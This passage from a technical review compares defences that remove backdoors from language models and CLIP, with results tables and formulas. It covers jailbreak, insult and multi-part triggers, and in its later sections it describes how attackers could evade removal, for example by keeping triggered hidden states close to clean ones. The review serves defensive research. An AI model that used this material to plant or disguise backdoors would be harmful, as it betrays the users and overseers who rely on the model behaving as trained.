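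Iwahana and colleagues tested their planted-backdoor method in a case where the planted and unknown backdoors caused different behaviours. The unknown backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, while the planted one made it begin its answers to ordinary questions with "You are stupid". In this test, the same fine-tuning introduced both backdoors.

| Model | ASR of the jailbreak trigger: before → after removing the insult backdoor | Same, after removing a planted jailbreak backdoor |
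|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% → 61.6% | 76.8% → 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% → 83.8% | 80.8% → 1.0% |

The removal training almost completely eliminated the insult, its target behaviour, from all three models. Iwahana and colleagues say that it barely reduced the jailbreak backdoor's ASR. That is true of Mistral, but the 34-point drop in Qwen suggests some overlap between the two behaviours. Qwen's MT-Bench score also fell from 5.26 to 4.26, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop in ASR.

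The comparison changes both the backdoor and the training data. Removing the jailbreak backdoor involves training on 200 refusals of harmful requests, whereas removing the insult backdoor presumably involves training on ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The lack of refusals in the insult experiment could explain some of the difference in results, even if the two backdoors share much of their mechanism. Adding the same refusals, without a trigger, to that experiment would separate the effect of the training data from that of the backdoor.

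The method also worked on behaviours other than jailbreaks, but the defender has to suspect the right behaviour, because the planted backdoor needs the same target as the unknown one. When the targets matched, the method cut the ASR of insult backdoors in Mistral from at least 96% to 3% or less. In Llama, the trigger of a backdoor that causes wrong answers to school mathematics problems had reduced accuracy to 2.0%, and removing a planted backdoor of the same kind restored it to 70.5%.

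### CROW: smooth changes between layers

CROW avoids naming a behaviour. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the idea that a clean model's hidden states change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. For a text of $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers, they measure this with a consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[1-\cos\big(h_{\ell,t},\,h_{\ell-1,t}\big)\Big].$$

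Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The loss is zero if every layer leaves the direction of every hidden state unchanged.

The defender takes an ordinary text with input vectors $e$ and changes each number in them by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss:

$$e'=e+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_e\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(e)\big).$$

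The weights then train to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(e)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(e'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second makes its layers respond smoothly to the disturbed input. CROW needs only 100 ordinary examples and took less than four minutes on one A100 chip.

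A layer that changes the hidden states only slightly can still amplify the small disturbance that a trigger causes at the input, although Min and colleagues argue that it can't. For example, $f(h)=h+0.01\sin(1000h)$ is never more than 0.01 from $h$, but its slope reaches 11, so it can make a tiny difference in $h$ about 11 times larger. Training on disturbed inputs probably reduces some of this amplification, but their formula doesn't guarantee it.

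The experiments are more persuasive. The main ones tested five backdoor attacks, each with two target behaviours, which were answering with a particular sentiment and refusing requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five attacks.

| Model | Target behaviour | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
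| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 92.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

CROW also cut the ASR of a backdoor that inserts a harmless line of code from 63.4% to 0.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The ASR stayed above 5% for 4 of the 30 backdoors behind the table, although Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings it below that level. The highest was 25%, for a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B with a trigger made of several parts. For the refusal backdoors, average MT-Bench scores fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the model.

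The defender needs some knowledge of the harmful behaviour to choose $\alpha$, the weight on smoothness, well. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 19.6% after treatment at the original setting, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the ASR below 3%. Min and colleagues say that refusal backdoors need a somewhat higher $\alpha$. They could see this because they had the trigger and knew the target behaviour. A defender with neither can't tell that $\alpha$ is too low, and setting it high as a precaution can make the model perform worse. In the code model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

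None of these backdoors was a jailbreak. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, CROW did even less against the other two jailbreak backdoors than against the random string. The ASR fell only from 92.9% to 90.9% for the Shakespearean style and from 77.8% to 76.8% for the sentence structure. Their low learning rate could also explain these results, so we don't yet know whether CROW can remove such backdoors.

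Min and colleagues ran CROW on a clean model to see whether it protects against ordinary jailbreaks. The GCG jailbreak attack succeeded on 63% of harmful requests to the untreated Llama-2-7B, 42% after CROW with $\alpha=5.5$, and 29% with $\alpha=11$. So smoothing the layers makes a model harder to manipulate in general, and CROW's success against a backdoor doesn't show that it acted on anything specific to that backdoor.

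### InverTune: inferring the attacker's target

A defender could also try to discover the target behaviour from the model. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In the paper's tests, adding a trigger to any picture makes CLIP match that picture with the word "mushroom".

InverTune first looks for one perturbation that makes CLIP mislabel as many pictures as possible, without aiming for any particular label. It then picks the label whose share of the predictions rises most:

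$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\big[P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big].$$

With the strongest attack, the number of pictures labelled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The method identified the right label for all six attacks, although one was nearly a tie, with "mushroom" rising by 26.4 percentage points and "agaric", a type of mushroom, by 26.0. On a clean model, the leading label changed from run to run, so a label that leads in every run might be a sign of a backdoor.

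Sun and colleagues also found that perturbed pictures and pictures with the real trigger formed separate clusters in CLIP's picture features, though both mostly matched the text "mushroom", the attacker's target. The search had found the target without reproducing the trigger's features. Their theorem that the perturbation and the trigger are functionally equivalent doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the final label. The theorem also assumes that the trigger's direction is the most efficient way to change a picture's label.

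Once InverTune has the label, it reconstructs a trigger for that label and adjusts the neurons that respond to it, rather than retraining CLIP against this perturbation. This cut the strongest attack's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. The result shows that a mismatched perturbation can reveal the target, but not that training against one would remove the backdoor. The whole procedure lowered the clean model's accuracy by less than 0.7 points.

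The idea would be difficult to apply to a chat model. The picture collection in this test, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels to count, whereas a language model's possible answers are practically unlimited. An untargeted search on harmful requests would probably also point to compliance in every chat model, backdoored or not. The idea seems more promising for a backdoor with a narrow output, such as one web address, which might keep appearing in answers to unrelated prompts.

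### A list of feared behaviours

A defender who can't infer the target could prepare for many. Each behaviour $k$ on the list would need $N_k$ prompts $x_k^i$, good answers $y_{s,k}^i$, bad answers for the search, and its own perturbation $\delta_k^{*}$. BEEAR's outer step would then minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta^{\ell}(x_k^i,\delta_k^{*}(\theta)),\,y_{s,k}^i\big)$$

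plus the usual loss on ordinary prompts. Iwahana and colleagues suggest the equivalent for their method, which is to plant several backdoors with different targets and remove them together. They warn that this could reduce the model's usefulness, and they did not test it.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. If BEEAR took as long on each behaviour as it did on the chat models in its original tests, 20 behaviours would take about two hours on eight H100 chips. Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed one backdoor in less than nine minutes on a single, cheaper chip.

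Writing good examples is harder. "Sure" works as an example for many kinds of harmful request, but there is no equally simple example for insecure code, a slanted product recommendation or a slightly wrong dose of medicine. Some items on the list also conflict. Training against jailbreaks teaches the model to keep refusing when its hidden states are perturbed, while training against excessive refusal teaches it to keep answering. The two goals are compatible as long as the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a large enough perturbation could remove that ability.

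A longer list also gives the defender more chances to suppress something legitimate. Zeng and colleagues warn that someone could use BEEAR to censor harmless content they dislike.

The list might also protect against behaviours that are not on it. When Sun and colleagues planted two backdoors in CLIP, one round of repair left both working on fewer than 3% of pictures. When they planted four, three still worked on 21% to 23% of pictures after the first round, and a second round brought all four below 3%. But all of these backdoors came from the same kind of attack and differed only in the label. The results of Bouger and colleagues suggest that this wider protection is less dependable in language models.

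The product a defender plans to build is probably the best guide to what belongs on the list. A company that makes a coding assistant has reason to fear insecure code and stolen passwords, and can collect examples of both. A general chatbot gives an attacker many more possible targets, and its maker has less idea which examples to collect.

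## Backdoors that one shared perturbation does not cover

BEEAR trains a model against one perturbation at one layer, added to the last few tokens of the prompt. A backdoor that violates any of the assumptions behind this design may survive.

| What BEEAR assumes | Backdoors that may survive |
|---|---|
| One shift reproduces most of the trigger's effect | Several backdoors in one model that cause different shifts |
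| The shift is present at the chosen layer | A backdoor that acts mainly in later layers |
| The shift reaches the last few tokens | A trigger in several parts that the model combines late |
| The shift is large enough for the search to find something similar | A trigger that barely changes the hidden states |

LAT doesn't need one shared shift, because it chooses a separate perturbation for each prompt, but its search can still miss a backdoor.

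### Two backdoors with unrelated shifts

Suppose a model has two backdoors and its hidden state has only two numbers. One trigger shifts the hidden state by $(3, 0)$ and the other by $(0, 3)$. The average shift is $(1.5, 1.5)$, which has a squared length of 4.5, half the squared length of each trigger's own shift, which is 9. For $k$ equally long shifts at right angles to each other, the average's squared length is $1/k$ that of each shift, or 12.5% for eight backdoors.

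Two jailbreak triggers in one model are unlikely to be this unrelated. If their shifts have equal length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the squared length of their average is $(1+c)/2$ times that of either shift. Iwahana and colleagues measured cosines of 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, which would give 80% to 90%.

BEEAR doesn't average the shifts, however. It searches for any perturbation that causes the bad behaviour, and one route is enough. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request when

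$$\max(w_1h_1,\ w_2h_2)-2$$

is positive. Both weights start at 1, and without a trigger both hidden numbers are 0. In the first round, the search might find $(4, 0)$, and retraining might lower $w_1$ to 0.4. This disables one trigger and leaves the other working as well as before.

| Shift | Margin at the start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$, one trigger | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
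| $(0, 3)$, the other trigger | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| $(1.5, 1.5)$, their average | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

BEEAR resets the perturbation to zero before each round. Raising $h_1$ now increases the margin less than raising $h_2$, so the next search may find the perturbation $(0, 4)$. Retraining against it disables the remaining trigger. Repeated rounds can therefore disable backdoors one after another.

Repeated rounds of training may still fail to remove these backdoors, because each round trains the model only against the newest perturbation and nothing in the loss keeps it resistant to earlier ones. A defender could fix this with little extra effort by storing the old perturbations and training against all of them. It would also be safer to stop after several searches in a row find nothing than to stop when the MT-Bench score settles.

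Some models might need only one round. If the margin were $w_1h_1+w_2h_2-2$, the search would raise $h_1$ and $h_2$ together and might find $(2, 2)$. Retraining could then lower both weights to 0.4, which would disable both triggers. Zeng and colleagues treated eight models, each with a single backdoor, so their results don't show which of these examples is closer to real models.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

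Bouger and colleagues studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors each. Each trigger is a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switch the output to French or German, two make it positive or negative, two print "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two switch the output to capital or lower-case letters.

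Backdoors were removed one at a time by training the model on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the original continuation left unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the control left the backdoors working, so any effect on the other backdoors came from the removal examples.

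Removing the German backdoor from this model also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Most of these effects ran in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones. Whether removing one backdoor suppresses another therefore doesn't depend only on how similar their target behaviours look to a person.

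The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in all the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average ASR stayed close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. They suggest that a fixed-sentence backdoor may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing it would then change components that other backdoors use, while removing the others would not change enough of the components it needs.

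To test whether similar internal changes explain the pattern, they compared what each removal did to every attention head and every MLP (the other main component of a layer). Let $\bar d_{b}^{(c)}$ be the average change in the output of component $c$ after the removal of backdoor $b$, measured at the last token of prompts containing $b$'s trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}^{(c)}$ be the change on the same prompts after the removal of a different backdoor, $b'$. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, is

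$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_c\big|\bar d_{b'}^{(c)}-\bar d_b^{(c)}\big|.$$

A small distance means that both removals changed the same components by similar amounts. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, successful removals ended with a distance below 300, while unsuccessful ones stayed above 300. The ASR remained high until the distance dropped below a threshold, then fell sharply.

Across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The paper reports the Llama and Qwen figures as means, but for the two smallest of these models they match the correlation over all backdoors pooled. The mean of the per-backdoor correlations is lower, about 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.73 for Qwen3-1.7B, partly because these models had barely learned some of the backdoors.

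The correlation also doesn't show that similar changes cause the suppression. When a model stops responding to the French trigger, the components that would have produced French must behave differently, which by itself could reduce the distance. The distance also depends only on how much each component changed, so two removals could change a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A defender can't compute the distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires the backdoor's trigger.

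All eight triggers have the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. Bouger and colleagues tested this on one pair of backdoors by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They note that a pair with a stronger link, such as French and letter case, would have been a better test.

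More encouragingly, removal transferred between backdoors from different stages of training. Gaperon's makers planted its two language backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing one language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, so a defender's training can affect a backdoor from a much earlier stage.

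These experiments used real triggers in training, so they don't show whether a BEEAR perturbation would have the same side effects. If it did, a defender who trained against one behaviour could expect to weaken some others too, but could not count on removing a backdoor that prints a fixed sentence.

### Several triggers for the same behaviour

An attacker can plant several triggers in one model without making any of them much less effective. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three triggers ("James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France") that make models mislabel text. In all three models, which had 2 to 3 billion parameters, each trigger's attack success rate (ASR) stayed within about two percentage points of its rate when planted alone.

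Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's hidden states. But three triggers that share one mechanism could coexist just as easily, and another of their results suggests some sharing. When they trained a Llama model only on the trigger "James Bond", the word "James" alone activated the backdoor 42.7% of the time. When they added triggers made of similar words, such as "Jim Bar", this rose to 70.9%. If the triggers do share a mechanism, BEEAR could disable them all by retraining against one perturbation.

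Iwahana and colleagues tested a similar case with jailbreaks. They used one round of fine-tuning to give each model all three backdoors from their main experiments plus their own "BadMagic" backdoor, then trained "BadMagic" away. The table shows the ASR before and after this removal.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% → 0% | 96.0% → 3.0% | 65.7% → 0% | 14.1% → 0% |
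| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 0% | 89.9% → 4.0% | 56.6% → 0% | 42.4% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% → 2.0% | 87.9% → 2.0% | 60.6% → 1.0% | 23.2% → 1.0% |

Utility didn't fall in any of the models, so they weren't refusing everything. The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks. That model already answered 42.4% of harmful requests without a trigger, and the trigger sentence structure added only 14 percentage points, so much of the later drop came from restoring ordinary refusals.

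The defender also had an advantage here because the model learned the known and unknown backdoors together. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to plant the known backdoor afterwards. Iwahana and colleagues tested this with "BadMagic", but with only one unknown backdoor at a time. Lin and colleagues, who also plant known backdoors to remove unknown ones, report average ASRs of 2.9% to 5.9% after treatment across word, sentence and paragraph triggers.

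These experiments did not use BEEAR, but they suggest that several jailbreak backdoors can work similarly enough for one treatment to remove them all. Even when the Shakespearean trigger was the model's only backdoor, it still worked on more than half of requests after BEEAR, so having several triggers is unlikely to be the main reason BEEAR works poorly on jailbreaks.

### Triggers in several parts

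An attacker can split a trigger into parts and scatter them through the prompt. Iwahana and colleagues used "2024" and the random string as the two parts, again alongside a "BadMagic" backdoor. After they trained "BadMagic" away, the ASR fell from 65.7% to 0% in Llama, from 49.5% to 1.0% in Qwen and from 32.3% to 0% in Mistral.

They report the ASR only for the whole trigger. If the random string worked by itself, the model never had to combine the parts, and the test was no harder than one with an ordinary trigger. Giving the model each part separately would show whether the random string was enough.

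In BEEAR's closest test, Zeng and colleagues placed a full copy of a 60-token trigger paragraph at each end of the prompt. BEEAR removed that backdoor completely, but the model could have responded to either copy alone.

The distance between a trigger's parts alone shouldn't affect BEEAR much, because attention can bring information from anywhere earlier in the prompt to the last token. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that triggers can still work when long stretches of text separate their words. The layer at which the model combines the parts matters more. If the model combines them by layer 9, the combined signal can already be in the hidden states that BEEAR perturbs.

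If the model combines the parts of the trigger at layer 20, the hidden states of the last tokens at layer 9 may not show that the complete trigger is present. BEEAR could still find a perturbation at layer 9 that causes the bad behaviour, because it affects all the later layers. But retraining could teach the model to block that perturbation before it reaches layer 20 and leave the connection there intact. Perturbing a later layer would be a better test.

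### Backdoors spread over many components

A trigger in one piece can also work through many parts of the network. This is less of a problem for BEEAR than it might seem, because the components' effects add up. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads and then of its MLP to the hidden state. If the last token is the same with and without the trigger, the shift there after layer $\ell$ is

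$$\Delta h_\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\big(\Delta a_j+\Delta m_j\big),$$

where $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta m_j$ are the changes that the trigger causes in the outputs of layer $j$'s attention and MLP. A hundred small changes can add up to the same vector as one large one, and the same perturbation would imitate both.

BEEAR's perturbation can't imitate later attention heads that attend to the trigger's tokens again, so it would only partly match a backdoor that gets half of its effect this way.

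Studies have located backdoors in different parts of the model. Lamparth and Reuel, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), identified MLPs as the most important components. Bouger and colleagues summarise two later studies. In one, Yu and colleagues could suppress a backdoor by disabling about 3% of attention heads. In the other, Baker and Babu-Saheer found signs of backdoors concentrated in the deeper layers of a Qwen model, in a pattern that depended on the trigger's complexity.

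The other heads may still play a part despite the 3% figure, because disabling a few components at one point can stop a signal that passes through many in sequence. Kim and colleagues edited every layer from 12 to 34, each with its own backdoor direction, so their success doesn't show that changing a single layer would be enough.

The evidence about where some backdoors sit doesn't show how BEEAR performs as backdoors become more spread out. Zeng and colleagues could have tested this on their eight models by counting how many components they had to disable to stop each trigger from working. Comparing those counts with BEEAR's results would show whether the more widely spread backdoors were harder to remove.

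### Attackers who expect the defence

The attackers behind all the backdoors so far did not try to resist BEEAR. Zeng and colleagues argue that resisting it would be hard because BEEAR already nests one optimisation inside another. An attacker who wanted the best possible backdoor would have to optimise over the result of both, and efficient methods for such problems are underdeveloped for models of this size.

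They also doubt that an attacker could make a backdoor's shifts less uniform and still have the backdoor work reliably. They leave both questions to future work and report no experiments with an attacker who knows about the defence.

The argument covers only the best possible attack, though, and an attacker needs only one that is good enough. The attacker could achieve that by breaking one of BEEAR's assumptions, without calculating how the defender will retrain the model. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack that keeps triggered hidden states close to clean ones retained an 82% ASR after BEEAR, against 44.5% for a version that does not. Both versions worked every time before BEEAR was applied, so BEEAR did poorly even on the easier one. The comparison covers a single data set, but it is direct evidence that BEEAR depends on how far the trigger shifts the hidden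 states.

Iwahana and colleagues didn't test such attackers against their own method either. They are optimistic for a different reason, which is that the defender of a downloaded model plants the known backdoor after the attacker has finished, so the attacker can't see which trigger and examples the defender will use. A defender using BEEAR could gain some of the same advantage by varying the layer, the harmful requests and the unwanted answer, although an attack that works against many settings would still succeed.

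### What a defender could measure

A trigger that changes the model's answer must also change the last token's final hidden state. If the trigger causes only a small shift in the middle of the network, that shift must grow in later layers, and a defender can look for that growth without knowing the trigger.

One way is to measure the smallest perturbation that causes the bad behaviour at each layer:

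$$\epsilon_\ell=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{adding } \delta \text{ at layer } \ell \text{ causes the behaviour on at least half of the prompts}\}.$$

BEEAR's search does not penalize large perturbations, so to find $\epsilon_\ell$, the smallest perturbation size that works at layer $\ell$, the defender would have to add a size limit and lower it until the search fails. Dividing $\epsilon_\ell$ by the typical distance between the hidden states of two ordinary prompts at that layer would make the values comparable across layers. An unusually low value at one layer would suggest that the model is very sensitive to a small signal there.

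Perturbations can jailbreak ordinary chat models too, so the defender would need measurements from several clean models of the same design to know what size of perturbation is unusual. The search may also miss the smallest perturbation, so the measured size is only an upper limit on the true minimum, and a high value is weak evidence of safety.

The defender could look for several backdoors by running the search many times from random starting points instead of always starting at zero. If the successful perturbations fall into groups that point in different directions, the model has several routes to the behaviour, and retraining should cover all of them. After each round, the defender could retest every stored perturbation to see whether an old route has reopened. Some of these routes would be ordinary ways past refusal, so the number of groups wouldn't equal the number of backdoors.

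The defender could also plant a few known backdoors before using BEEAR and measure their ASR afterwards, which isn't possible for the attacker's backdoor because its trigger is unknown. The known backdoors should have different kinds of trigger, such as a writing style and a string split into several parts, and the defender shouldn't use these triggers in the retraining. If BEEAR leaves one of the known backdoors working, it may well have left the attacker's too. Even if it removes them all, the attacker's backdoor could be harder to remove, particularly if it was trained for much longer.

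Weights offer a check that doesn't depend on how far the trigger moves the hidden states. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a defence called ProtoPurify, which trains pairs of models on the same data with and without a simulated backdoor. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives the change due to that backdoor, and averaging these changes over many simulated attacks gives a prototype $p$. If $w$ is the difference between the suspect model and its clean base model, the defender compares the two at each layer:

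$$s_\ell=|\cos(w_\ell,p_\ell)|.$$

In the paper's experiments, this score tended to rise with depth and jumped at a particular layer. From that layer on, ProtoPurify weakens the parts of the weight change that resemble the prototype. A backdoor might change the hidden states at layer 9 very little and still leave a recognisable change in the weights.

The comparison requires the clean base model, which the defender in Zeng and colleagues' setup doesn't have. But many downloaded models are fine-tuned from public ones, so the base is often available. The prototype also comes from attacks the defender already knows how to simulate, so a backdoor that changes the weights differently could score low at every layer.
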